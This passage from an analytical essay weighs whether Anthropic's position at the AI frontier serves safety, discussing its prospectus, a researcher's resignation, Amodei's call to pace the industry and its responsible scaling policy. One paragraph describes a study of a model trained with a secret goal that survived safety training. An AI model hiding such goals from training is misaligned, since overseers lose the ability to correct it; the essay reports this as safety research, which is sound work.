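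Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports. Lawyers include such warnings partly to prevent lawsuits, so they don't commit the company to anything. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and mentioned existential risk only briefly. The company may have chosen that tone for a financial audience, but in 2023 Amodei raised extinction with senators who were focused on other issues.

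### A resignation and an essay

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. According to NDTV, he left before his shares had vested. His departure counts against the founders because a colleague who shared their fear decided he could no longer work for them. It also shows that, five years after its founding, Anthropic was still hiring people who took extinction seriously enough to give up money over it. One resignation from a company of 5,300 doesn't show how many others agreed with him and stayed.

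On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that AI self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside the companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, which led to METR's staff working inside the company. OpenAI promised to follow, but Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

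The essay is good evidence that Amodei was still worried. Few chief executives about to sell shares would say publicly that their industry was moving too fast, and a slowdown would hurt a company whose value depends on growth. Cynics can answer that an agreed slowdown suits whoever is ahead when it begins, and that Anthropic launched a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay. Evaluators with laptops cost the company far less than delaying a release would.

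Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic won't slow down alone. That fits Version 3.0 of the RSP and what Amodei asked of Congress in 2023. The founders have consistently wanted a slower, more careful industry, but between 2023 and 2026 they gave up their promise to slow down first.

### Is staying at the frontier a safety strategy?

Anthropic's founders would reply that going first might achieve nothing, and that they do more good as a leading company than they could from the sidelines. Part of their case concerns research. In 2023 a Vox reporter watched Evan Hubinger's team plan a version of Claude with the secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, to see whether ordinary safety training would remove the deception. The following year, Hubinger and colleagues reported that hidden behaviour survived safety training best in the largest models. Researchers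 with only small models might have missed the problem.

That result supports having large models, but not having the best ones or selling them. Anthropic did the experiment when, by most accounts, OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead of anything it had. The research argument therefore fits the old approach of staying close behind at least as well as it fits the present one. Anthropic's case would be stronger if researchers found that some serious danger appears only in the newest models, months before it reaches the models just behind them. The case would be weak if nearly all of Anthropic's important safety results could be reproduced on year-old models.

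Another part of the argument is that a leading company can influence others by setting an example, and that people take its warnings seriously because it has the evidence. The responses of OpenAI and the Senate to Anthropic in 2023 give this some support. But METR, which first proposed policies like Anthropic's, has never built a frontier model. Anthropic's retreat from its pause promise could also encourage other companies to relax their rules, just as its policy could encourage them to write some.

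The case against Anthropic is that a strong competitor makes every company hurry. The best evidence would be internal records showing that OpenAI or Google shortened its testing because of an Anthropic release. Outsiders rarely see such records, though lawsuits have produced similar ones. It would also count heavily against Anthropic if its models visibly affected its rivals' schedules but its example had no visible effect on their safeguards.

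In "Core Views on AI Safety", Anthropic promised that if safety proved extremely hard, it would gather the evidence, sound the alarm and try to get the world to stop. Critics have asked what evidence would convince it, and it has never given a clear answer. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology. Fourteen months later he was calling for the industry to slow down. He can evidently change his mind, but nobody outside the company could have predicted what would change it.

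Version 3.0 of the RSP asks Anthropic to delay when both the risk and its lead are significant, which provides another test of its priorities. Mowshowitz judged that autumn that Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI's next releases. A lead of a few weeks may not be significant, and Anthropic decides what counts as significant. But if its leaders ever have a lead of many months, believe what Amodei wrote in September, and still release the next model on schedule, it will be very hard to keep calling work at the frontier a safety strategy.
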